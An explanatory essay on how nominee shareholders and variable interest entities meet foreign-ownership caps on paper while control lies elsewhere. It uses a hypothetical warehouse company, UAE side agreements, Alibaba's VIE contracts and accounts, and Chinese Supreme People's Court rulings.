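# Nominee shareholders and variable interest entities: how legal ownership limits are met on paper while control lies elsewhere

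## Ownership caps, nominees and control without ownership

Many countries limit how much of a company foreigners may own, or reserve its top posts for their own nationals. Some investors have responded with arrangements that register the shares in a local person's name while someone else votes them, collects the income and decides when to sell. The simplest uses a nominee shareholder, who is registered as the owner but holds the shares for someone else and follows that person's instructions. A more elaborate one is the variable interest entity. In China, this means a company that holds a licence closed to foreigners and belongs on paper to Chinese citizens, but whose contracts give control of it to a group registered offshore. Alibaba, the e-commerce company, is the best-known user.

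### A company with 51 local shares

Suppose a country caps foreign ownership of warehouses at 49%. Ms Sabo, a citizen, and Northgate, a foreign logistics firm, set up a company there, Quay Storage, with 100 shares at 10 each. Sabo buys 51 shares for 510 and Northgate buys 49 for 490. The registrar records both holdings and issues the licence. On these facts, Sabo can outvote Northgate on anything decided by simple majority. She is entitled to 51% of any dividends and may sell her shares to any buyer the law allows.

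Sabo does not have 510 to spare, so Northgate lends it to her without interest, repayable only when the company closes. Northgate takes a pledge over her 51 shares as security, and she can no longer sell them without its consent. She then signs a proxy that lets a Northgate employee attend shareholders' meetings and vote in her place, and she cannot revoke it while the loan is outstanding. Northgate now casts all 100 votes and picks the directors.

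A third document gives Northgate, or anyone it names, the option to buy Sabo's shares at any time for 510. Northgate cannot hold the shares itself while the cap stands, but it can name another citizen to buy them if Sabo becomes difficult, and it can buy them itself if the cap is lifted. Because the price is fixed, Sabo does not benefit from any rise in the shares' value if the option is used. If Quay Storage grows until it is worth 5,000, her 51% would fetch 2,550 in an open sale, but under the option she gets 510, all of which she owes on the loan.

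A service contract can also shift yearly profit to Northgate. Quay Storage hires Northgate to supply software, training and a brand name, and the directors, whom Northgate chose, approve the fee. If Quay earns 100 before the fee and the fee is 90, it pays the remaining 10 as dividends, 5.1 to Sabo and 4.9 to Northgate, so Northgate receives 94.9. If the services would cost 90 on the open market, the fee shifts no profit. If they would cost 20, the fee removes 70 from the profit available for dividends, of which Sabo would have received 35.7. In both cases the share register still correctly shows Sabo owning 51% and Northgate 49%.

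The 49% limit in this story is an ownership cap, a legal limit on the share of a company that a class of persons, usually foreigners, may hold. Sabo is a nominee shareholder. *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023), published by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines a nominee shareholder as one who votes on another's instructions or receives dividends on another's behalf. Sabo has handed over the vote itself, which goes further than voting on instructions.

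The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately benefits from or controls an asset, even if the register names someone else as its owner. FATF uses the term only for human beings, so it can apply to the people who control Northgate but not to the company itself. Countries may use a shareholding threshold of at most 25% to identify beneficial owners, and a clerk who applied only that threshold would record Sabo. Under the FATF definition, however, holding shares as a nominee never makes someone a beneficial owner. The definition also points to other sources of power, including loan terms, the right to appoint most of the senior management, and family ties.

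Northgate's hold over Sabo's shares is contractual control, which is power over a company that rests on agreements such as options, pledges and proxies rather than share ownership. Actual control is the practical ability to decide what a company does, as distinct from the legal right to decide. Different parties can hold the two, as they would if Northgate left its proxy unused for ten years while Sabo ran the warehouses as she liked. For reviews of foreign investment, *§ 800.208 Control* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines control as the power to decide important matters "whether or not exercised", and lists proxy voting and contractual arrangements alongside majority shareholding.

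### What the caps are for

Governments have given several reasons for capping foreign ownership. The OECD's *Global FDI restrictions rise for the first time since 2018* (2025) lists those common in the 1970s and 1980s: to shelter young industries, protect jobs, keep part of the profits at home, obtain technology and guard against harmful investors. National security now weighs more heavily. Limits on media and land have a separate history. In 2014 Russia's parliament cut the limit on foreign ownership of media companies to 20%, and one of the bill's authors said this would protect the country from Western influence. Cambodia's constitution reserves land ownership for Khmer nationals.

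These aims do not all require the same thing of the local holder. A cap meant to keep profits at home works only if the local holder receives them, and in Quay Storage the service fee prevents that. If the cap is meant for security, the local holder must be able to block decisions. The proxy removes that power, so the security aim would fail even if Sabo collected her full 51 a year. A legislature that writes "51%" into a statute has usually not said which of these aims it has in mind, and the percentage alone does not secure either.

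The rules also differ in what they restrict. Most limit the shares that foreigners can hold. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that favours lowering such barriers, finds that these equity caps are still the most widespread restriction, especially in transport, media, telecommunications and agriculture. Other rules limit voting power. Canadian regulations for telecommunications carriers define a "qualified corporation" as one in which Canadian shareholders beneficially own and control at least two-thirds of the voting shares, and which non-Canadians do not control in some other way. Other rules reserve board seats or management posts for nationals, as Indonesia did for the leadership of large electricity projects until it repealed the requirement in 2024.

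Reserving a post does not solve the problem of nominees, because a director can be a nominee too. FATF describes a trade in "signatures for sale", in which a nominee director knows little about the company and has no say in it, while the real owner acts through a power of attorney. Some of these directors sign undated resignation letters on the day they take office, so that the owner can dismiss them at any time and even backdate the dismissal.

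The usual measure of how restrictive a country is, the OECD's *FDI Regulatory Restrictiveness Index*, does not capture these arrangements. It uses official legal texts to score equity limits, screening, limits on key foreign personnel and other restrictions, such as those on buying land. On a scale from 0 (open) to 1 (closed), the average across 104 economies rose from 0.1186 in 2023 to 0.1193 in 2024. The OECD noted that an older version of the index did not address implementation. A country that enforces its 49% cap on foreign ownership can get the same score as one where investors routinely use nominees to get around the cap.

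### The same contracts in the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates long required that nationals hold at least 51% of an ordinary limited liability company on the mainland, until a reform in September 2020. According to *Doing business in the UAE*, a guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons, many foreign investors engaged a national to hold the 51% "effectively as a nominee", typically for an annual fee, under a private side agreement that limited the national's share of profits and role in management.

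The In-House Lawyer's *Side Agreements in the UAE*, written under the old law, describes an arrangement very close to Quay Storage's: a loan for the shares, repayable when the company dissolves, then a pledge of the shares, a proxy for general meetings and an assignment of the dividends. It also gives the best defence of the practice, which is that each step is an ordinary transaction. Creditors may lend, borrowers may pledge, shareholders may appoint proxies, and the company's memorandum correctly states who holds the shares. If the law punished a national who honestly signed such papers, it would be hard to explain why it should not also punish one who pledged the same shares to a bank.

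The combination of terms distinguishes this arrangement from an ordinary loan. A bank expects repayment with interest and leaves the votes and dividends to the borrower unless the borrower defaults. A lender who charges no interest, expects repayment only when the company is wound up, and takes the votes and income from the first day has in effect bought the shares, though they are registered in someone else's name. But a court has to read all the documents together to see this, and the registrar sees only the memorandum.

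Lawyers who drew up these documents had limited trust in them. Bowden (2015), in *Minority shareholder protections in the UAE*, called the commercial story behind them "entirely false" and said that no adviser in the country would give a clean opinion on whether a court would enforce them. His most practical advice, which hardly concerns contracts, is to run the company's management, control its bank accounts and keep few assets in it, so that there is little to lose in a dispute.

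Such contracts can be in one of three legal situations. The first is lawful structuring, an arrangement that the law permits and that the parties could show to a regulator. Examples include a broker who holds clients' shares in the firm's own name and a nominee who discloses the person behind the shares where the law requires it. Chambers' *Transparency, licensing or prohibition* reports that a 2025 act in the Bahamas bans nominee directors but subjects nominee shareholders to a transparency requirement.

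Tolerated avoidance defeats a rule's purpose, but the authorities know about it and mostly leave it alone. Courts in the Emirates gave it some protection. Mondaq's *The known secret side arrangements* describes case 2009/211, in which the Dubai Court of Cassation awarded the financial interest in nominee shares to the person who had paid for them. But according to the same article, no court would then register a foreigner as the legal owner of more than 49%.

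Illegal concealment means hiding or lying about the real owner where the law requires truthful disclosure. For sectors that remain restricted in the Emirates, Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2025* (2025) warns that authorities may treat side agreements made to get round the 51% rule as void, and that false information or nominee structures can lead to prison in serious cases. Even so, the line between legal and illegal arrangements is unclear. Another part of the Mondaq article says the country's law against concealment arguably covers only activities reserved entirely for nationals, which would exclude the common 51/49 company.

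After the reform let foreigners own most mainland companies outright, many asked their nominees for the shares. *Parting ways*, by the regional law firm Al Tamimi & Company, reports that some nationals handed them over, with or without payment, while others went to court claiming to be genuine shareholders. The company's constitutional documents supported their claim, and the old law barred testimony that contradicted the memorandum. Even a nominee who has been silent for years may therefore have a real claim to the shares.

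### The right to decide and the power to decide

Sabo lost her say because she signed it away, but a person can also keep every legal right and still decide very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents economists' standard model of how this happens. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority", and they attribute the gap between the two to information.

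The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects and proposes one. Beforehand all the projects look alike, and some are bad enough that picking one blindly is worse than doing nothing. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent has a favourite too, and if the principal accepts it she can expect αB, where α, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how close their interests are. By spending effort the principal learns what every project is worth with probability E; the agent learns it with probability e. Her expected payoff is

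E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − (her cost of learning).

The first term covers the case in which she is informed and takes her own favourite. The second covers the case in which only the agent is informed. She could refuse his proposal, but then she would get nothing or have to choose blindly, which is worse. So she approves it, and the agent has real authority without formal authority.

How often this happens depends on what knowledge is worth to her, which works out as (1 − αe)·B. Take B = 100 and an agent who is informed nine times in ten. If α is 0.8, following him yields 72 on average and knowing for herself yields 100, so knowledge is worth 28. If α is 0.2, following him yields only 18 and knowledge is worth 82. Now let learning cost her 70E². She will choose to be informed 20% of the time in the first case and about 59% in the second, and the agent's own choice goes through 72% of the time against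 37%. (This holds the agent's effort fixed. In the full model he works less when she overrules him more, which is one reason a sensible principal may not want to check everything.)

Aghion and Tirole add other conditions that give the agent more real authority. A principal with too many subordinates has less time to check each one, and an urgent decision leaves less time for checking at all. When several owners split the returns, each has less reason to check, and under plausible assumptions about the effort involved, the group as a whole checks less.

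If Sabo had signed no proxy at Quay Storage, she would vote her own 51 shares. The service fee would still cut her share of every 100 of profit from 51 to 5.1, and in the model the value of informing herself falls by the same factor of ten. Northgate runs the warehouses and keeps the accounts, so on routes, prices or a new building she would probably vote as Northgate suggests, and she would be right to, given what she knows. But she needs no expertise to see that raising the fee from 90 to 95 would halve her dividend, and on that question her interests and Northgate's are opposed. Her formal authority would matter there, which gives Northgate a good reason to want the proxy signed before the question comes up.

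The model fits the nominee imperfectly. In the model, the principal hires the agent and can overrule him whenever she has learned enough. Sabo owes her position to the party she is supposed to hold in check, and under an irrevocable proxy she could not overrule that party however much she learned. Real authority is also hard to observe from outside. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal, so a low count can mean that either side is deferring to the other.

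Every ownership cap, and every law that reserves a post for a certain kind of person, depends on the person who holds legal title or office also making the decisions. The Emirates example and the model together suggest that the holder is likely to do so when they can refuse without losing the position, know enough to see when to refuse, and have enough at stake to bother.

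## How Alibaba controls companies it does not own

China restricts foreign investment in internet companies through ownership caps and complex licensing rules, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. These restrictions were a problem for Chinese start-ups around 2000, because the foreign venture capital funds willing to back them expected to cash out by selling shares on a foreign stock exchange.

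The web portal Sina got around the ownership restrictions with its US listing in 2000, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026). Investors bought shares in an offshore company that controlled the Chinese business by contract, without owning it, and included the business's results in its own. Chen (2022), in *China’s recent regulation of variable interest entity structures*, still uses Sina as the example of this structure. Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com and Meituan later used it too.

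Sina had adapted the red-chip structure, which Chinese state firms had used to raise money since the 1990s. A red-chip company is registered outside mainland China but has its business inside it. The company can own that business through shares if the sector is open to foreigners, but in closed sectors such as internet services and games, contracts replace the shares at one link in the chain.

### The chain of companies

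When a pension fund in Ohio buys one of Alibaba's American depositary shares on the New York Stock Exchange, that share represents eight ordinary shares in Alibaba Group Holding Limited, a Cayman Islands company that runs no business itself. According to the group's annual report for the year to March 2026 (Alibaba, 2026), this company owns all of a second Cayman company, Taobao Holding Limited, which owns all of Taobao China Holding Limited in Hong Kong, which owns all of Taobao (China) Software Co., Ltd. on the mainland. Taobao Software supplies software and technology services for Taobao, the group's shopping site.

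Another mainland company, Zhejiang Taobao Network Co., Ltd., holds the site's licence. Neither the pension fund nor any Alibaba company owns shares in it, but contracts tie it and its owners to Taobao Software.

A mainland Chinese holding company owns the shares of Zhejiang Taobao Network, and two partnerships each own half of that holding company. Behind the partnerships are four Alibaba insiders, all Chinese citizens: Jessie Junfang Zheng, Xiaofeng Shao, Zeming Wu and Fang Jiang. Tracing the contracts instead of the shares leads to the Cayman company and, through it, to the pension fund in Ohio.

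Alibaba has many such licence holders, which it calls VIEs. The same four people indirectly own those for the Tmall shopping site and for Alibaba Cloud.

### Five contracts in place of shares

The contracts do the same work as those at Quay Storage, but they close several gaps that would have let Ms Sabo keep something.

As Alibaba describes its usual terms, the mainland subsidiary lends the registered holders the capital that owners would normally put in themselves. The holders may use the loan only to acquire the VIE or for business that the subsidiary has agreed to. The subsidiary can demand early repayment at any time. When the holders repay early, it may buy their shares for the outstanding amount or name someone else to buy them. The holders also promise not to sell the VIE's business, its main assets or their shares to any third party.

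The exclusive call option replaces two other rights: to gain when the company grows in value, and to decide who owns it next. In most of Alibaba's VIEs, the subsidiary can have the VIE cancel the holder's capital, and can then put in new capital itself or name someone else to do so at the same price. The price is the capital originally paid in or the lowest price Chinese law allows, whichever is higher. The subsidiary cannot use the option in breach of Chinese law, so while the restrictions last it has to name someone who qualifies as an owner.

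Suppose a holder paid in 10 million and the company is now worth 1 billion. Normally the holder would receive 10 million on leaving and owe that amount on the loan. If the law required a market price, the holder would receive 1 billion but would have to give Alibaba's subsidiary everything above 10 million, less tax. Sabo's option had no clause requiring this, so she would have kept the gain if a court had insisted on a fair price.

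Each shareholder signs an irrevocable proxy that lets anyone the subsidiary chooses exercise the shareholder's rights, including voting and appointing directors. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the shareholders have signed away even their formal authority.

Ownership also protects an asset from other people's creditors, and the equity pledge gives Alibaba a rough equivalent. The holders pledge all their shares to the subsidiary, which then ranks ahead of their other creditors. The pledge secures the loan and every other promise in the set, so a holder who defied the proxy would risk losing the shares. After a breach, however, the subsidiary gets first claim on the money from an auction or sale, not the licence. The buyer would presumably have to be Chinese while the restrictions last, so the pledge is probably more useful for deterring a breach than for remedying one.

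The exclusive services agreement takes the place of a shareholder's right to profit. The VIE buys services from the subsidiary for a fee that the subsidiary proposes, within the limits of Chinese law, and Alibaba says this transfers "substantially all of the profits". Under the option agreement, any dividend a VIE shareholder receives also belongs to the subsidiary. The shareholders therefore keep none of the profit, whereas Sabo kept 5.1%.

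The contracts cannot give Alibaba an owner's standing in company law. A majority shareholder can vote in a new board, but Alibaba has to rely on the nominee shareholders to honour the proxy, and on Chinese courts or arbitrators if they refuse. Alibaba says no Chinese court has yet tested these contracts.

### From one nominee to several

Chinese internet groups have usually registered their VIEs' shares in the names of individuals. Alibaba refers to the "key man and succession risks" of doing so. If one person holds the shares, that person's death or divorce could transfer the licensed company to someone who never signed the contracts, and a shareholder who quarrels with the group has considerable leverage.

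For most of its VIEs, Alibaba now uses the arrangement of holding company and partnerships described above, which it calls the Enhanced VIE Structure. Each partnership's general partner is a company formed by selected Alibaba insiders with Chinese citizenship. The general partner designates individuals as limited partners. They must be Chinese citizens and belong either to Alibaba's management or to the Alibaba Partnership, a body with the right to nominate directors of the Cayman company. If one of them dies or leaves, the company registered as the VIE's shareholder stays the same. The contracts bind every layer, from the VIE up to the individuals.

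This reduces the damage any one person can do. It helps less if the managers as a group fall out with the outside shareholders, because all the holders come from that group. Alibaba still lists conflicts of interest with its VIEs' holders and directors among its risks. The best-known case is the transfer of the payments company Alipay, which led to a dispute between Yahoo and Alibaba.

Unlike Sabo, an outsider who knew little about warehouses, these holders help run the group and know its business well. The circle they come from also has a say, through the Alibaba Partnership, in who sits on the board of the Cayman company. Hong Kong's listing rules treat that right as a form of weighted voting, which gives some people more say than their shares would.

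The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a division in which foreign investors receive the economic benefits while operating control stays within the Chinese firm, so it is too simple to say that foreigners control Alibaba's licence holders. Zhao argues in *Variable Interest Entity, Offshore Domesticated Foreign Finance, and the Political Economy* that Alibaba's case challenges the usual idea that geography determines whether capital is foreign, and calls this kind of money "offshore domesticated foreign finance". Alibaba arguably satisfies the purpose of China's limits if that purpose is to have Chinese people run Chinese websites, but it does not if the purpose is to keep the profits from foreigners.

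### Part of the group in New York, Chinese-owned in Beijing

The name "variable interest entity" comes from American accounting. A parent company consolidates the companies it controls, meaning it adds their revenue, costs, assets and debts to its own. Control usually means a majority of the votes, but a separate test applies to entities controlled by other means. Under that test, a company must consolidate an entity if it has the power to direct the entity's main activities and also stands to bear its losses or receive its benefits. Accountants call the company that meets both conditions the primary beneficiary.

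*Redrawing the Map of Global Capital Flows* (Coppola, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) quotes an older version of the test, under which the primary beneficiary was whoever bore most of the expected losses or received most of the expected returns. A passive financier with no say in the business could have qualified under that version, whereas the two-part test also requires power.

Northgate would easily pass the test at Quay Storage, because the proxy gives it the power and the service fee and the option give it nearly all the gains. At Alibaba, the power comes from the proxies, and the benefits come from the services agreements and the options. Neither part of the test depends on who the registered shareholder is.

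American standard-setters tightened these rules after Enron, an energy company, hid debts in entities that it ran but did not officially own. They wanted to make companies disclose control they would rather hide. Alibaba, by contrast, benefits from reporting its control, because its accounts can include the companies that hold its licences only if it consolidates them. It warns investors that it would have to remove these companies from its accounts if it lost its contractual control.

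*China in Tax Havens* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2023) points out that the offshore company presents its contracts to investors as equivalent to equity, while the operating company attests to Chinese regulators that Chinese residents own it outright. Both statements can be true because the accounting test concerns power and money, while the statement to the regulators concerns title to the shares. Chinese citizens own Zhejiang Taobao Network's shares through several layers, but a Cayman company directs it and takes its profits.

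The answers differ only because the two countries use different tests for different purposes. When US authorities review foreign investments, they count proxies and contractual arrangements as possible sources of control. If Chinese regulators applied the US test to internet licences, they would very likely find that a Cayman company controls Zhejiang Taobao Network.

Alibaba's claims on the VIEs remain contractual even though it consolidates them in its accounts. In March 2026 members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that investors in these structures sometimes buy shares in an offshore shell without knowing it. They added that such investors have only weak contractual claims and no right as shareholders to take part in the operating company's decisions. The first point applies less to Alibaba than to some other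 companies, because Alibaba warns at the start of the company description in its annual report that investors may never hold equity in the VIEs.

Investors seem to value control by contract less than ownership. *When Enron Met Alibaba* (2017) compares Chinese companies with and without VIEs on Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to what its assets would cost to replace. The ratio was as much as 35% lower for companies with VIEs. The contracts may not explain the whole gap, because VIEs are common among internet companies, which differ from other companies in many ways. But the discount fell mainly on companies with a higher risk of government intervention or of managers enriching themselves, as expected if investors doubt the contracts.

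### Where the revenue and assets are

Alibaba's major VIEs, which account for most of the revenue and assets of all its VIEs, took in RMB119,561 million in revenue from outside customers in the year to March 2026. That was about 12% of the whole group's revenue of RMB1,023,670 million (about $148 billion). Alibaba says that subsidiaries it owns hold the significant majority of its assets and directly take in the significant majority of its revenue.

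Alibaba's accounts also show the fees charged to the VIEs under the services agreement. The last column of the table below adds these fees back to the VIEs' operating result to show roughly what the VIEs would have earned without them.

| Year to March (RMB million) | Major VIEs' outside revenue | Share of group revenue | Fees to Alibaba's subsidiaries | Operating result after fees | Operating result before fees |
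|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 90,662 | 9.6% | 11,689 | −4,735 | 6,954 |
| 2025 | 98,433 | 9.9% | 17,130 | −1,946 | 15,184 |
| 2026 | 119,561 | 11.7% | 21,510 | −187 | 21,323 |

The fees exceeded the entire operating profit before fees in each year, by 68% in 2024, 13% in 2025 and less than 1% in 2026. In 2026 the major VIEs had revenue of RMB133,404 million, including sales to other group companies, and an operating loss of RMB187 million. They still reported net income of RMB6,777 million, but nearly all of it came from items outside their operations. Some of the fee must pay for real services, as it might at Quay Storage. But given Alibaba's own description of what the fee achieves, these figures are hard to read as the result of ordinary bargaining over price.

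When Alibaba consolidates its accounts, the fee cancels out because it is a cost to the VIE and revenue to the subsidiary. Outside shareholders see a single profit figure and don't need to know which company earned it.

Excluding what other group companies owed them, the major VIEs held about RMB134 billion of assets in March 2026, or 7% of the group's total. They owed other group companies RMB105 billion, and their shareholders' equity was only RMB1.3 billion, compared with RMB1,061 billion for the group. This is consistent with Bowden's advice to foreign investors in the Emirates to keep few assets in a company owned by a nominee, though Alibaba may have had other reasons.

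Most of Alibaba's revenue never enters a VIE. At Quay Storage, by contrast, the capped company owned the warehouses, and Northgate had to draw the profit out afterwards. The restriction applies to the company that holds the licence, and Alibaba can largely decide what else that company holds. A stricter limit on foreign ownership would make no difference, because Chinese citizens already own all of that company's shares.

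Alibaba could lose more than 12% of its revenue if it lost the VIEs, because they hold licences that the rest of the business needs and generally operate the websites and apps. For example, merchants pay an Alibaba subsidiary for advertising on Taobao, but the site's licence belongs to a VIE, Zhejiang Taobao Network.

The VIEs' share of the business is also growing. Their property, equipment and intangible assets rose from RMB18 billion to RMB44 billion in the year to March 2026, and are now worth more than those of the subsidiaries that serve them. In the same year the rest of the group sent the VIEs RMB72 billion in cash and received RMB47 billion back, whereas a year earlier it had received more than it sent. Alibaba depends on its contracts with the VIEs somewhat more than it did two years ago, though it can still say that most of its value is elsewhere.

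### Capital that the official statistics miss

If a fund in Boston buys $1 million of Alibaba shares, official US statistics record a $1 million investment in the Cayman Islands, because they classify investments by where the issuer is registered. In 2017 such statistics showed $3.9 trillion of foreign portfolio investment in the Cayman Islands, whose economy produced about $5 billion a year.

Coppola and colleagues reworked the figures, assigning each security to the country of the issuer's ultimate parent. They combined seven commercial databases to link companies in tax havens to their parents, then used the holdings of investment funds to estimate what share of each country's investments in each haven to reassign. For example, if Chinese groups had issued 60% of the Cayman shares that American funds held, the researchers would reassign 60% of all American holdings of Cayman shares to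 China. The method assumes that funds invest much as other investors do. They checked this assumption against the portfolios of US insurers and Norway's sovereign wealth fund and got similar results.

Official figures for 2017 put American holdings of Chinese shares at $154 billion, but the corrected figure was about $700 billion. Most of the difference came from the Cayman Islands. The correction more than tripled the figure for the euro area, to over $320 billion. Of the 25 Chinese companies in which the funds had the most money, twelve were Cayman companies with VIEs and only nine were registered in mainland China.

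China's own accounts also miss much of this. They record what the offshore company has invested in its mainland subsidiaries, which does not change with the share price in New York. Between 2016 and 2018, the market value of China's offshore-listed companies rose by nearly $1 trillion, while the country's recorded foreign liabilities rose by far less. Coppola and colleagues estimate that counting these companies at market value would cut China's net foreign assets from $2.1 trillion to about $1 trillion.

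Using data to the end of 2020, Clayton and colleagues found that about 70% of foreign portfolio investment in Chinese shares went through affiliates in tax havens. Treasury & Risk (2023) reported estimates from the same research project that American and European investors held $1.4 trillion in shares and bonds issued by Chinese companies' offshore vehicles.

That total overstates the money that depends on VIE contracts. It includes bonds that state companies such as Sinopec issued through the British Virgin Islands, probably for reasons unrelated to ownership caps. It also counts the full value of companies like Alibaba, which holds most of its assets in subsidiaries it owns. The total is better described as money in Chinese groups that raise capital offshore, many of which need a VIE to operate legally.

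The gap in the official figures remains. Preliminary U.S. Treasury data (2026) show that American investors held $3,073 billion of Cayman securities at the end of 2025, more than for any other country, but only $318 billion of securities from mainland China. Much of the Cayman total is unrelated to China, and some of it traces back to American groups, so the difference is not an estimate of hidden Chinese holdings.

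The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capital Markets and China* (2024) estimates from company filings that two-thirds of the Chinese companies listed in the United States use a VIE. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chinese Companies Listed on Major U.S. Stock Exchanges* (2025) counts 286 listed Chinese companies in March 2025, together worth $1.1 trillion. If the two-thirds estimate still held, about 190 of them used VIEs.

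Few new offshore listings use a VIE. Caixin reports that 28 of the 470 approved since China introduced new filing rules in 2023 did, or 6%. That figure covers Hong Kong and other markets as well as the United States, so it is not directly comparable with the two-thirds, but geography alone probably does not explain such a large difference. Most of the money in these structures is in companies that listed before the rules changed.

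## Why Chinese courts and regulators tolerated these contracts, and the tightening of 2026

No Chinese statute approves the contracts behind a variable interest entity (VIE), and none bans them in general. Investors bought in anyway, and by July 2021, 196 Chinese companies had listed shares using a VIE, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's regulations on variable interest entity structure and recent developments* (2023). A contract that a court might not enforce lasts only while its signatories gain more from keeping it than from breaking it, and while officials leave it alone, and both conditions have failed at times.

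### When the local holder stops cooperating

The best-known failure happened at Alibaba. Yahoo invested $1 billion in Alibaba in 2005 for a 40% stake, and Yahoo and the Japanese group SoftBank together came to hold more than 70%. Alibaba's payments service, Alipay, needed a new licence from a Chinese regulator. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, was concerned that the foreign shareholders would make the licence harder to get, and he moved Alipay into a Chinese company he controlled. Yahoo's share price fell 9.8% after it disclosed the transfer in 2011. Yahoo said neither it nor SoftBank had known of the transfer, but Alibaba replied that its board had discussed it.

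The three companies settled that summer. Alipay stayed with Ma's company, and Alibaba received a right to part of Alipay's profits and part of the proceeds from any sale or listing. Yahoo and SoftBank, with 70% of Alibaba between them, would normally have expected to keep one of its most valuable businesses. They got money instead, and probably could not have got much more, because Alipay might have lost its licence if they had taken it back.

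In 2010 GigaMedia, a games company based in Taiwan, fell out with the local head of T2CN, its games business in Shanghai, who kept T2CN's seals. In China a company's seal serves as its signature. Banks and government offices act on papers that carry it, so whoever holds the seal can move money and file changes, and an owner without it can do very little. GigaMedia lost control of T2CN and stopped including it in its accounts. Something similar happened at ChinaCast, an education company listed in the United States. After losing their posts, the registered shareholders of its operating company took the financial seals, withdrew most of the cash and transferred the operating company to an outsider.

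A holder's divorce or death can also disrupt a VIE, even if the holder means no harm. In 2010 the former wife of the founder of Tudou, a video site, sued in Shanghai for part of his stake in the company that held the site's licences, claiming the stake was marital property. Tudou put off its Nasdaq listing until the case was over. Hong Kong's stock exchange has since required applicants with VIEs to disclose how they would cope with a holder's death or divorce.

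Most nominee shareholders have not seized the companies registered in their names, probably mainly because they would lose money by doing so. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a Cayman company worth $10 billion and is also the registered owner of its licence holder. The licence holder would be worth only $800 million on its own, because another company in the group owns the software and the brand. A founder who seized it would gain at most $800 million and destroy much of a stake worth $1 billion. A hired nominee with no shares in the Cayman company could gain up to $800 million without losing such a stake. If the licence holder also owned the software and the brand, even the founder might profit from seizing it.

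### Two rulings from the Supreme People's Court

China's highest court has ruled on arrangements of this kind twice in cases that investors still cite, and the results look contradictory.

The first case began in 1995, when the Hong Kong billionaire Nina Wang wanted shares in the new Minsheng Bank. Foreigners could not then own any part of a Chinese financial institution, so her company, Chinachem Financial Services, provided about $11 million to a mainland firm, China Small and Medium Enterprises Investment, which used it to buy 6.5% of the bank and take a seat on the board. According to Han Kun Law Offices' *Legal Analysis on Recent Rulings related to VIE Structure* (2013), the money was a loan whose interest equalled the dividends on the shares, and under separate agreements the mainland firm held the shares on Chinachem's behalf and voted as Chinachem instructed. Within three years the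 mainland firm claimed the shares as its own.

The dispute spent 12 years in the courts. In late 2012 the Supreme People's Court held that the agreements were invalid because they used a nominee to get around the rules on foreign investment in finance. The court found that this amounted to "concealing illegal intentions with a lawful form", one of the grounds for voiding a contract in China's Contract Law. The mainland firm kept the shares, by then worth about $700 million, but the court made it pay Chinachem more than $300 million, up from the $15 million or so that a lower court had ordered. Chinachem received over 27 times its original investment, so an investor can still profit from a contract that a Chinese court holds void.

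The other case concerned Ambow, an education group with a Cayman parent and a standard set of VIE contracts. In 2009 its Chinese licence holder bought 70% of two schools in Changsha from Yaxing, a property developer, and paid partly in the Cayman company's shares. The share price fell sharply while Yaxing was still barred from selling, and Yaxing then sued to undo the sale. It argued that foreigners could not invest in compulsory education and that the buyer was a front for a foreign company, so the sale was again a lawful form hiding an illegal purpose.

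In 2016 the court upheld the sale, for reasons set out in *VIE validity still unsure*, a note by the American law firm Pillsbury. The court treated the buyer as a Chinese company because its registered shareholders were Chinese, even though their capital came from abroad and they had signed a proxy. Ministries had issued the investment ban that Yaxing relied on, but only a law passed by the national legislature or a regulation of the State Council, China's cabinet, can void a contract. A State Council regulation on schools run jointly with foreigners might have applied, but the court deferred to the Ministry of Education's view that control by contract was not direct involvement in running a school.

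The judges declined to rule on the VIE contracts because these were not at issue between Yaxing and Ambow. They also sent the ministry a separate opinion urging it to supervise foreigners' de facto control of schools more closely, and to punish it where necessary. Norton Rose Fulbright reports that the market took the judgment as a good sign. Pillsbury is more cautious and thinks the judges felt constrained. Pillsbury's reading seems better, since judges who thought VIEs harmless would probably not have asked a ministry to act against them.

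The cases differ partly because of who was suing. Chinachem and its nominee were fighting over the nominee agreement, so the court had to decide whether it was valid, whereas Yaxing had not signed Ambow's VIE contracts and was trying to escape from another deal. The court also weighed the investment rules differently. It found that Chinachem had circumvented laws and regulations on finance, but in Ambow it found only ministerial rules and one regulation that the responsible ministry thought irrelevant. This second difference may not protect VIEs for long. Pillsbury notes that a State Council list was due to replace the ministerial one, which would give judges the grounds they lacked in Ambow.

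Han Kun told its clients that the contracts also differed. Chinachem's agreements stated explicitly that the mainland firm was holding the shares for someone else. VIE contracts treat the registered shareholder as a true owner who has chosen to give up the voting rights, and the profits move as service fees, which Chinese law allows. The licence holder and all its shareholders usually sign, and the authorities register the pledge, which had not happened at Minsheng. These are mostly differences of drafting. A judge who looked at who ended up with the votes and the money could treat the two arrangements alike, and Han Kun concedes that no legislation or judicial interpretation defines an "illegal intention". But Ambow gives Han Kun's argument some support, because the court in that case accepted that shareholders who sign away their rights remain shareholders.

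Arbitrators have been less careful than the judges in Ambow. In 2010 and 2011 a Shanghai tribunal voided what appear to have been typical VIE contracts over an online games company. Online games were unusual because a circular from the press regulator and two other bodies specifically prohibited foreign control by contract. Arbitration awards are confidential and do not bind anyone outside the case, and even the Supreme People's Court's judgments do not bind lower courts.

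The court has been more consistent about plain nominees. In 2018 it ruled against a nominee holding of an insurer's shares. Caixin's *Court Strikes Down Insurer Ownership Through Third Parties* (2018) cites an official who said that regulators can hardly ever identify such holdings unless a whistleblower reports them or the nominee and the real owner fall out. Lawyers expected the ruling to expose more of these holdings, because a nominee who knows that the agreement is invalid can refuse to follow instructions. This lets the state enforce an ownership cap with little effort, since it does not have to find the nominees itself.

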